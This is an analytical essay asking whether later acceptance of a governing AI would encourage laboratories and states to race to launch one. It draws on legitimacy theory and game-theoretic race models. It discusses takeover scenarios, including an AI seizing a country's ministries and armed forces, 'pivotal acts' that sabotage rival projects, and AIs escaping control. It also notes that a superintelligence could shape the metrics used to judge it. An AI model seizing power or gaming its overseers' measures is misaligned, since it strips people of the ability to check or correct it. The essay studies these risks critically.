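# Would accepting a governing AI after the fact reward racing to launch one?

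## What it means to launch first and be accepted later

A governing AI is an AI system that makes or enforces the highest political decisions for a state or the whole world. None exists yet, but political philosophers and AI governance researchers discuss the possibility because the heads of large AI laboratories expect systems far more capable than people within years, and such a system could end up in charge. One concern is that if people and states would later accept a governing AI that ruled well, a company or government able to build one has less reason to ask permission first and more reason to hurry.

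Suppose a private laboratory trains a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of cognitive work. One weekend the laboratory's directors let it take control of their home country's ministries, payment systems and armed forces without approval from parliament, the courts or the voters. The next ten years go well. Wages rise, the courts clear their backlog, and nobody goes to prison for complaining about the AI. In the eleventh year the directors ask the public to accept its rule as rightful.

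The laboratory is the launcher, meaning the company, state or group that puts a governing AI in power without authority to do so. The AI in this story is a steward, meaning it is well aligned (it reliably pursues the goals it ought to have) and rules in the interest of those it governs. The directors want later legitimation, in which the public treats rule that began without authority as rightful because of later consent or good results. A public that agrees gives the AI recognition, the act of treating a ruler as entitled to rule. Recognition doesn't settle whether the AI is in fact entitled to rule, since a country could recognize an AI that isn't entitled or refuse to recognize one that is.

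### Ruling well and having the right to rule

A supporter would probably defend keeping the AI by listing what it has done, but such a list does not establish legitimacy as the philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) defines it in *Justification and Legitimacy*. For Simmons, justifying a kind of state means showing that it is morally acceptable and more advantageous than having no state. A particular state is legitimate only if it has the exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to coerce those who refuse. Simmons takes the distinction from John Locke, for whom this right depends on the actual history between ruler and subject, and above all on whether the subject freely consented.

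Simmons draws a comparison with a business, which can be efficient, useful and exemplary towards its willing clients and still have no right to make you a client and bill you. Providing unsolicited benefits does not create a right to give orders either. He finds a closer parallel to the laboratory's AI in Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and does not redistribute their holdings. If someone imposed such a state by force on people who had not consented, it would have no greater right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would, even if it protected everyone.

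This account sets no deadline for consent, so an AI could become legitimate after it starts governing. But it would gain authority only over the people who consented. If eight in ten voters freely agreed to its rule in the eleventh year, it would gain authority over those eight and none over the other two. A defender of the AI could fairly reply that ordinary governments also fail this severe standard, since, as Simmons himself says, almost nobody chose to live under a state.

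The standard also excludes acceptance produced by indoctrination. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects, and he counts only free and informed consent. His objection is stronger when the ruler is a superintelligence that has controlled schools and news for ten years.

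Simmons describes his Lockean position as the minority one. Immanuel Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to live under one and to obey the laws of the state where they find themselves, whether or not anyone ever consented to it. Simmons replies that a duty to join some civil society does not establish a duty to obey a particular one, but he also quotes John Rawls, Thomas Nagel and Ronald Dworkin, who tie legitimacy closely to justification. On their view, ten years of good government would count for much more than they do on his. However, the laboratory's country had a working government before the launch, and an argument from the need for government supports the old one at least as well as its replacement.

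Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends a test that seems more favourable to the steward. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement. He adds that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself, which is plausibly true of setting drug doses but not of choosing whom to marry. A steward would easily pass on vaccine schedules. It is much less clear that it would pass on the constitution, because a people may have good reason to settle that for itself even if it does so somewhat worse. Critics have made the related argument that political authority needs some special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*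 argues that his main test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) asks what happens to these theories when the ruler is a superintelligence. He starts from what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone has the right to command because they know more. Rost still regards Raz's test as the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, since subjects don't have to follow the AI's reasoning. They only have to judge its record, as people judge central banks by checking whether inflation hit the target.

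Rost argues that the check fails with a superintelligence because the AI changes so much that nobody can say with confidence how the country would have fared without it, and because it can foresee and shape the measures by which people would judge it. An outside auditor might catch crude cheating, but working out whether the measures still capture what people care about may take abilities that only the AI has.

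Republican political theory gives another reason for doubt. In Philip Pettit's version, a person is unfree whenever someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. So even a perfectly benevolent steward would dominate its subjects if they had no effective way to overrule it.

The laboratory's AI has no mandate and is much less constrained than the one Rost examines. His has a limited constitutional mandate, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost still finds that it fails structurally on four of six criteria: legitimacy, non-domination, keeping to its mandate, and resilience. He thinks better institutional design might repair the last two.

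Rost drew his criteria from democratic and republican theory, so one could object that a ruler nobody can understand was bound to fail them. He answers that the same criteria give mixed results for central banks, emergency powers and sentencing algorithms. This shows that the criteria can distinguish among human institutions, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a reader who cares only about outcomes can still reject them. Rost himself calls the appeal to outcomes the strongest case for AI government. His argument is better read as explaining why people could not verify the steward's claim than as proving the claim false.

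Rost also expects people to accept such rule whether or not they should. He writes that when an AI oversteps its mandate in a crisis, handling the crisis well makes people likely to approve afterward.

### What authority to launch would consist in

Calling the laboratory's act unauthorised implies that somebody could have authorised it. The best-known attempt to say who is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the Apple co-founder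 Steve Wozniak. Rost puts the number of signatories at over 133,000.

All the conditions have to be met, so even a laboratory with a flawless safety case would need public buy-in before building the system. Under later legitimation, the request would come ten years afterwards. What would count as buy-in is much vaguer. The text that Roussel and colleagues quote does not specify a voting procedure or which public has to agree, and an AI with power over the whole world would affect far more people than one country's voters. The text also concerns the development of superintelligence, and putting a superintelligence in charge of a government is a further step. That step would seem to require at least a statute, a referendum or a constitutional amendment, and for a world government presumably some treaty among states.

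Polls do not show what Americans would accept as permission to govern them. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, a figure from the Institute's own polling that they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated. (Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Institute.) This finding is about safety and shows only that most Americans want a condition on development.

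The Statement's critics mostly attack its feasibility. Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. If they are right, someone else might launch first while a laboratory waited for buy-in.

### Who is racing, and what they expect to win

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the United States and China as the likely contenders, with private companies doing much of the building. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

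The belief that the first superintelligence would bring dominance starts from the fact that AI systems already help to write the software behind their successors. If each better system speeds up work on the next, progress could feed on itself in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A rival that began only a few months behind might then have no hope of catching up. Some analysts fear that the leader could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think that a non-state actor, as well as a state, could take over the world this way. The prize, meaning everything the winner gains over the loser, would then be about as large as a prize can be, since it would include power, money and security, and perhaps later recognition.

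Sceptics question each step. The political scientist James Fearon argues that cheap countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to pass the winner's methods to the loser before the lead brings much advantage. Even brilliant designs take time to procure and manufacture. Rendall and colleagues do not settle the dispute, and they doubt that anyone can. Their argument requires only that states may cut safety work or strike first out of fear of a decisive lead. They add that those most willing to abandon safety may finish first, which weakens the hope that the winner will launch a steward. The outcome they fear most is an AI that escapes everyone's control and governs on its own behalf.

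They also doubt that the race Americans commonly describe is under way. China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", they write, in a paper whose sources run to mid-September 2026. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as concluding that the story of China racing for lasting dominance came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Washington has also acted inconsistently, allowing exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

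Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's roadmap is not a state programme, though much of the American evidence also comes from companies. Rendall and colleagues stress that they are describing only China's public behaviour, which would not reveal a secret programme. They also warn that Beijing may start to race if it comes to believe that Washington already is.

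### Who can grant recognition, and what each controls

The directors in the opening case put their request to the public, but courts, foreign governments and international bodies could also accept or reject the AI. Citizens pay taxes and staff the ministries, so they can refuse to comply, and they can vote no if the AI holds a vote. Courts control whether its orders count as law, and a judge who declares a decree void gives every official a legal ground for ignoring it. Foreign governments control embassies, treaties, the country's assets in their banks, and whether its representatives may sue in their courts. International bodies such as the United Nations control seats and votes, and international lenders control loans.

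These parties can disagree. A contented population might accept the AI while neighbouring governments refuse to deal with it. Or foreign states might open embassies within a month because they want the trade, while judges at home still call the takeover a crime. Simmons remarks that international recognition tracks the moral legitimacy of states irregularly at best.

Citizens and judges are also less free than foreign governments to decide whether to accept the AI, because they live under it and it may influence what they read and who becomes a judge. Foreign governments decide from outside, at least while the AI governs a single country. If it governs the world, everyone who could recognize it is one of its subjects.

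People disagree about how the prospect of recognition would affect the next laboratory. Some argue that any chance of later acceptance adds to the benefit of launching first and so rewards racing. Others think power and security make up so much of the gain that granting or refusing recognition would hardly affect the decision to launch. A third group wants citizens and states to pledge now never to recognise an AI that took power without authority, an idea with roots in the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument for tying recognition to moral conditions. A fourth view is that people should accept the AI if it rules well but penalise whoever launched it.

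## The case that later acceptance rewards racing

Anyone deciding whether to launch a governing AI must weigh what they would gain if it ruled well against what they would lose if it didn't. Later acceptance affects only the gain. If the launch succeeds, a forgiving public lets the launcher keep their position, stay out of prison and take credit for the results. If it ends in catastrophe, there may be no court or electorate left to punish anybody, so the threat of punishment adds little to the launcher's expected losses. A public known to accept good results therefore makes launching more attractive, even though the risk of catastrophe is no lower.

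This argument is strongest where a launch ends either in lasting control or in a disaster from which nobody recovers. It is weaker where, for example, the army retakes the ministries after a week and the AI has done only moderate damage. The courts would still be working, and the directors would know before they started that they could go to prison.

### A launcher with no rivals

A simple calculation shows how much acceptance could matter. Suppose a launcher has no competitors and loses nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth zero. A successful launch that people accept is worth 50 to the launcher, and 20 of that comes from the acceptance, which brings foreign trade, officials who obey willingly and safety from prosecution. In a catastrophe, the launcher loses 100. These figures are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

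If p is the chance of success, launching is worth 50p − 100(1 − p) to a launcher that expects acceptance. That is above zero when p is above 100/150, or about 67%. A launcher that expects no acceptance gets only 30 from success, so it needs p to be above 100/130, or about 77%. These percentages are launch thresholds, the chances of success above which launching is worth more to the launcher than waiting. Each threshold equals the loss from catastrophe divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success.

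A laboratory that put its chance of success at 70% would expect to gain 5 by launching if it counted on acceptance, and to lose 9 if it didn't. Counting on acceptance would therefore lead it to launch despite a 30% chance of catastrophe. The public wouldn't have to promise acceptance to encourage a launch. If the laboratory saw a 50% chance of acceptance, the chance of success it needed to justify launching would still drop from 77% to about 71%.

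The ten-point gap depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be for the launcher. If the launcher's loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the thresholds would be 95% with acceptance and 97% without, so the launcher would want near certainty either way. The gap is widest, at about 13 points, when the loss from a catastrophe is roughly as large as the gain from success. Later acceptance would therefore mostly sway launchers who see a failed launch as no worse than a bad setback, and the public has most reason to fear those launchers. The calculation also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

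### Paying for good results after the fact

Charity funders have debated almost the same incentive. In an impact market, a charitable project's organizers sell certificates in it to investors, and a funder who later judges that the project did good buys the certificates. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, warned that investors profit if the project does good but pay nothing if it does harm, because certificates are worth zero whether a project is useless or disastrous. Suppose everyone expects a project to do more harm than good on average, but it has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will sell for $1 million. Those certificates are worth $100,000 today. Likewise, in the formula above, the launch threshold is zero if the decision-maker loses nothing in a catastrophe.

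The launcher of a governing AI has more reason for caution than that, because it would suffer in the catastrophe too. But it would still ignore most of the harm.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders could solve this problem by rewarding a project only as far as it looked like a good idea beforehand. The price of a certificate depends on the most generous funder who might ever appear, so careful funders can't do much to offset a careless one. Hindsight bias would also lead even careful funders to overrate a risky project that happened to succeed.

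A public could try this remedy too, by accepting a governing AI only if launching it had been a reasonable bet at the time. Hindsight would be a serious problem, because people would be judging the bet after ten good years and from records that the launcher and its AI had kept. The worry about one generous funder applies less here, because a single lenient party would give the launcher only part of what it wants. A foreign government can open an embassy, but it can't supply the tax payments and court rulings that citizens and judges control.

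The team behind one impact market replied to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt that prize contests have long rewarded outcomes without routinely causing catastrophes, and that anyone with money and a Twitter following can already pay people for whatever they like. They expected few investors to put much money into a project unless major funders had already said they wanted such work. They could also shut down their marketplace, a website, at any time. Other commenters compared impact markets to start-up investing, where people already take large risks for profit, and to limited liability, which is meant to encourage new ventures by protecting investors from some of the losses their companies cause.

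These points are reasonable for charity but less reassuring for governing AIs. The winner of a race to launch one could gain control of a country, which prize contests rarely offer. One reply to the start-up comparison was that a start-up usually grows if it works and stops if it doesn't, and that people it harms can sue. A governing AI, by contrast, might run the courts where those people would sue, and nobody may be able to stop it.

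Commenters also suggested making project leaders deposit money that funders could destroy if the project did harm, or making them buy insurance against the damage. One objection was that traders would move to a market without such rules. A more basic difficulty with a governing AI is that an unauthorised launcher doesn't ask anyone's permission, so nobody gets a chance to demand the deposit.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

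The argument so far has assumed that the launcher has no rival. Suppose instead that there are several contenders. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible danger can't be relied on to restrain them all, whatever the public does about recognition, if the catastrophe is shared, meaning that it harms the launcher, rivals and bystanders alike.

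In his model two states race to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of a working AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and D is what ruin would cost each state. The chance that the AGI is aligned is π, which rises the longer the states spend on safety research. S is the share of V that goes to the follower, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

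Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead once the first line exceeds the second. Setting the two lines equal gives the value at which a state will deploy to avoid coming second, V = I / ((1 − 2S)π). This value does not depend on D, because the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels.

In a hypothetical case, V is 50, I is 10, D is 100, π is 50%, and the follower gains nothing. The leader expects to lose 35 and the follower expects to lose 50. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow because leading reduces its expected loss by 15. If D rises to 1,000, the expected losses rise to 485 and 500, and leading is still better by 15.

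Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values of V in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With the same figures, a state will deploy to avoid coming second once V passes 20, but deployment is worth its risks only once V passes 120. If D is 1,000, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. (One of Tan's proofs has a sign error here, but the conclusion still holds.) The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, published a plain-language version in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

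Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first survives as long as fear of retaliation also keeps its enemy from striking. Not striking is therefore worth about zero, and D stays in the calculation. The prize needed to justify a strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with the destructiveness of the war. Without I, this is the earlier calculation for a launcher with no rivals, solved for the prize instead of the chance of success. With D at 100 and π at 67%, it gives a prize of about 50.

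If Tan is right, the public can't count on fear of catastrophe to slow a race already under way, because the harm from a catastrophe no longer affects the choice between leading and following. Public acceptance still affects that choice because it is part of V, the prize for winning. A public that looked likely to forgive the winner would therefore increase one of the few quantities that still affect timing. But with a rival close behind, the prize may be so far above the threshold that removing acceptance would change nothing.

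Tan also considers a contender that believes its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. In that case D affects the comparison again, and it favours launching. A state that puts the chance of alignment at 60% for its own AI and 50% for its rival's gains a further 10 from leading when D is 100, and a further 100 when D is 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes such beliefs to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The same term would discourage a laboratory from launching if it thought its rival was safer, though laboratories seldom say so publicly. A contender that believes only it can build a steward is probably also the most confident that people will forgive it for launching.

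### A model in which fear does favour a pause

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a different game. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1, a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, and both lose C if there is a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner gets everything. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes this bad.

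Pausing makes a state less likely to win, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is, though a large lead can offset some of that loss. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, each state races whatever the other does. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses even if the other races. Between those thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

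A pause becomes stable sooner when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the turning points drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause easier to sustain, because a state gains less from cutting corners when it may not win anyway. Unequal states can end up in "Subversion", the paper's term for an outcome where the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up.

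Acceptance can prevent a stable mutual pause because it makes winning worth more, so any given catastrophe is smaller by comparison. In the earlier example, a win was worth 50 with acceptance and 30 without. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 75, that would be 1.5 times the value of a win with acceptance, just too little for a stable mutual pause, and 2.5 times without it, which would be enough. If the loss were 100, a mutual pause would be stable either way.

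In the model, a state that pauses gives up less than it would under a real moratorium. A "pause" here means slower development with maximum safety, and if both states pause, one of them still wins. Even a state that pauses while an equal rival races keeps an 18% chance of winning. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win for as long as it lasted. The authors also acknowledge that real states would make a series of decisions instead of one, and that additional contenders would probably make a pause harder to sustain.

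### What the disagreement turns on

The two models differ mainly in whether one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan compares leading with following when someone is about to deploy. The chance of misalignment there is the same whichever state goes first, so a state that holds back gives up the prize and is no safer. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state that pauses and wins has removed a 15% risk, so the harm from a catastrophe still affects its decision.

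An informal forum post, *Claim*, shows how much this difference matters. In its model, two equally capable sides decide whether to accelerate AI development, and the first friendly AI immediately takes control of all other AI work. The world then risks catastrophe only once, so a second racer adds no danger. Both sides racing is always an equilibrium in this case, meaning that neither gains by dropping out alone, however slight the advantage of being first. If each side that accelerates runs its own separate risk, a second racer does add danger. Suppose being first is as good as a catastrophe is bad, and being second is worth nothing. Both sides will then keep racing only if each attempt has less than a one in three chance of disaster. The author warns that software did the algebra and nobody checked it carefully, but these conditions do follow from the payoffs.

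Tan accepts that restraint can work before a race begins, citing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. In his own model, the race is already on and the rival will deploy if given the chance. Which model applies depends on whether the United States and China are already racing in this sense, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is.

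The models also differ on what happens as people grow more afraid of AI. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become easier. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the largest models, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Tan expects little change even after a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous the technology is, unless governments respond by changing what the racers stand to win or lose. Contenders who trust only their own safety work might even speed up. He notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of the danger.

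Neither record settles the matter. The declaration stopped nobody from building larger models. But the acceleration Tan describes may have happened because the prize seemed to be growing, so it doesn't show that the danger had no effect.

Other recent models fall between the two. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms whose AI can advance beyond the level that safety research has made safe. The further it goes past that level, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms may pace themselves, with the leader stopping at a certain distance above the safe level until safety research or its rival catches up. They may also race, even when safety research moves almost as quickly as AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's findings on a contest of this kind. Firms can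 keep racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide their capabilities.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. So firms can race towards an expected loss without Tan's assumptions, though his stronger claim, that the size of the danger doesn't affect when a state deploys, does depend on those assumptions.

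### Harm from the plan itself

All these models concern the decision to race or deploy, but a launcher's plans could make a race more dangerous long before that decision. Some people who work on AI safety have argued that the first team to build a safe AGI should carry out a "pivotal act", using the AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. The AGI might hack competitors' computers or send out tiny robots to destroy their hardware. A laboratory that did this would already be governing, because it would be deciding who in the world may build AI.

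Critics argue that a laboratory does damage merely by intending to launch a governing AI. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, colleagues might come to see anyone who doubted the plan as a potential defector. Once it had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could interfere. Employees who left would tell other laboratories about the plan. Those laboratories would fear for their equipment, and perhaps for their own safety, and would cut corners to finish first.

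The critics also reject the assumption that the laboratory must act alone. They say it could show its most alarming capabilities to respected outsiders and ask them to help bring about regulation. Defenders of pivotal acts answered in 2022 that governments had seen many alarming results from gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, and still had not banned it. They argued that a single laboratory is so much more likely to succeed by acting alone than governments are to reach an agreement that this outweighs the mistrust it causes. Some added that laboratories already had ample reason to race, so secret intentions would make little difference.

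Nobody has measured how much such plans add to the race, so that last point may be right. But *Claim* gives a reason to take the content of the plan seriously. If rivals believe the winner will shut them down, they expect no later chance to build their own AI, which puts them in the version of the game where racing is always an equilibrium. A tradition of later acceptance would make such a plan easier to sustain, because the laboratory could tell uneasy recruits that the public would eventually approve, and even staff who were not power-hungry could believe it.

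### When many could launch, the most optimistic one does

Good intentions don't solve the problem either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take some action and who all care only about the common good. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. One person is enough, so the action happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, when many others could have done the same and had not.

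In the paper's model, people's errors in estimating an action's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the action's true value is −1, a single person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five.

The curse also magnifies the effect of later acceptance. Suppose that five laboratories could launch a governing AI, that the true chance of success is 50%, and that their independent estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the launch threshold is 77%, the chance that at least one laboratory's estimate exceeds it is about 2%. If expected acceptance lowers the threshold to 67%, the chance is about 22%. These figures are also illustrative, and they depend on how much the estimates vary. With a standard deviation of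 twenty points, the same change in threshold raises the chance from about 37% to 68%. In both cases, lowering the threshold affects the most optimistic laboratory's decision far more than a typical laboratory's.

Two assumptions behind the curse fit AI laboratories imperfectly. The first is that errors are independent, but laboratories read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people and use similar methods. If they all make the same mistake, having five of them is little worse than having one. The second is that an action is equally valuable whoever takes it, which a laboratory that trusts only its own safety work denies. But a laboratory's confidence in its own methods is itself an estimate that could be wrong, and the most confident laboratory is the most likely to act.

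Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence first. If that is impossible, each could estimate the action's value on the assumption that everyone else had judged it a bad idea. They could also obey existing laws or hold a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be morally better to include everyone affected in the decision, even if only a few people can carry out the action.

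Later acceptance weakens the reasons to follow this principle. A laboratory that expects forgiveness can treat opposition from other laboratories and the public as an obstacle that good results will eventually remove.

A defender of launching could point out that people who ignored the majority have sometimes done much good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the general public. A laboratory could claim that the public would have voted for its AI too, but it can ask the public before it launches, whereas Ellsberg could not have asked without revealing the secret.

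## The case that recognition would not change the decision to launch

Sceptics think launchers would care much less about recognition than in the earlier example, where acceptance made up 20 of the 50 that a successful launch was worth. They say that the launcher of an AI strong enough to take over a government would need very little from the public. They also doubt that hope of forgiveness motivates anyone to launch, since fear of a rival, money and faith in one's own safety work are reason enough. And they expect a norm against forgiving launchers to restrain only people who already respect norms.

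### An AI too strong to need acceptance

Recognition matters most to a ruler who depends on other people. A general who seizes a capital still needs officials to collect taxes and foreign banks to lend. A governing AI could do the officials' work itself, and if it could also disable other countries' weapons, its launcher would have little to fear from their refusal to recognize it. Tan similarly thinks the first AGI would let its owner dominate the other side militarily, politically and economically.

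If he is right, acceptance might add only 2 to the value of success instead of 20. It would then lower the launch threshold for a launcher with no rival from about 68% to 67%, compared with a drop from 77% to 67% before.

But the launcher has to decide before it knows how strong its AI will be. An AI that ran one country's ministries could still face foreign nuclear arsenals and strikes at home, and still need chips made abroad. A launcher that thought overwhelming power and this weaker position equally likely would value acceptance at about 11, which puts the threshold without acceptance at 72%. The sceptics' first argument is therefore strongest for launchers that are sure of total victory.

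### A rival about to launch

Fear of a rival also shrinks the effect of recognition. Suppose the launcher is certain that a rival will launch if it doesn't. The rival's AI has a 50% chance of success, and if it succeeds the loser gets nothing. Waiting is then worth −50 on average, from equal chances of 0 and −100. If the launcher's own chance of success is p, launching with acceptance beats waiting when 50p − 100(1 − p) is above −50, so p must be above 50/150, or about 33%. Without acceptance the threshold is 50/130, or about 38%. Recognition therefore moves the threshold by about 5 percentage points, compared with 10 when there is no rival.

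| Launcher's situation | Value of waiting | Threshold with acceptance | Threshold without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 67% | 77% |
| Rival has an even chance of launching | −25 | 50% | 58% |
| Rival certain to launch | −50 | 33% | 38% |
| Rival certain to launch, catastrophe costs 1,000 | −500 | 48% | 49% |

When the rival is certain to launch and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a launcher goes ahead if it thinks its AI's chance of success is above a fixed fraction of the rival's. That fraction is two-thirds with acceptance and 77% without it. A launcher that thinks its AI is as safe as the rival's is above both thresholds, so it launches whatever the public intends to do. Recognition would change the decision only for a launcher that thought its own AI was between 67% and 77% as likely to succeed as the rival's, and few laboratories describe themselves that way.

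These figures treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, which helps the sceptics' case, but the rival may want recognition too. Suppose two laboratories both put the chance of success at 70%, whichever of them launches. If they expect acceptance, each will launch even when it thinks the other would wait, because 70% is above the 67% threshold. Without that expectation the threshold is 77%, so neither has reason to launch alone, though each would still launch if it thought the other was about to. Refusing recognition therefore makes restraint possible where expected acceptance had ruled it out, but only if each laboratory can trust the other to wait.

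### Launching to keep someone worse from winning

Confidence in one's own safety work can make recognition irrelevant altogether. It does so through Tan's saviour premium, which equals D(π_self − π_rival), where D is again the cost of ruin and the two πs are the chances of alignment as the contender sees them. If the follower gets nothing and deployment costs I, the contender prefers to go first once the value of a working AGI is above:

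V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose I is 10 and the contender gives its own AI a 60% chance of alignment and its rival's 50%. If D were zero, the contender would prefer to go first only if a working AGI were worth more than about 17 to it. With D at 100, that threshold falls to zero. With D at 1,000, it falls to −150, so the contender would go first even if success left it much worse off. Recognition is only one part of V, and with D at 1,000 the contender would still go first if it lost every part of V.

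This is why Tan thinks the people who most fear a catastrophe and most distrust their rivals have the strongest reason to hurry. As evidence, he cites statements by three laboratory heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for staying at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described an American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian ones.

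These statements are weaker evidence than Tan suggests. They explain why the three men build AI, but none of them is a plan to put an AI in charge of a government. They are also convenient for companies that would want to build AI anyway. And if two rivals each think they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

The saviour premium depends on the contender's belief that it is safer than its rival. If inspectors with access to both laboratories found them equally safe, the premium would disappear, and the size of the prize would again affect the decision to launch. Reliable information about the rival would probably influence such a contender more than any statement about recognition.

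### How much of the race is about money

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much of the danger in a race comes from competition for commercial leadership. He models three laboratories passing through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a given rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning, relative to that rival, by 2.5.

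When the three race, each puts half its computing power into capability research. They finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

This gap of 69 percentage points has two causes. Speed improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, and each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan measures the effect of the first cause by awarding the prize through a lottery that ignores arrival dates. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates and leaves the contest in place, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

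| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% of the gap | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% of the gap | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. If a laboratory counts only a third of the danger, it in effect triples the weight it gives to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning.

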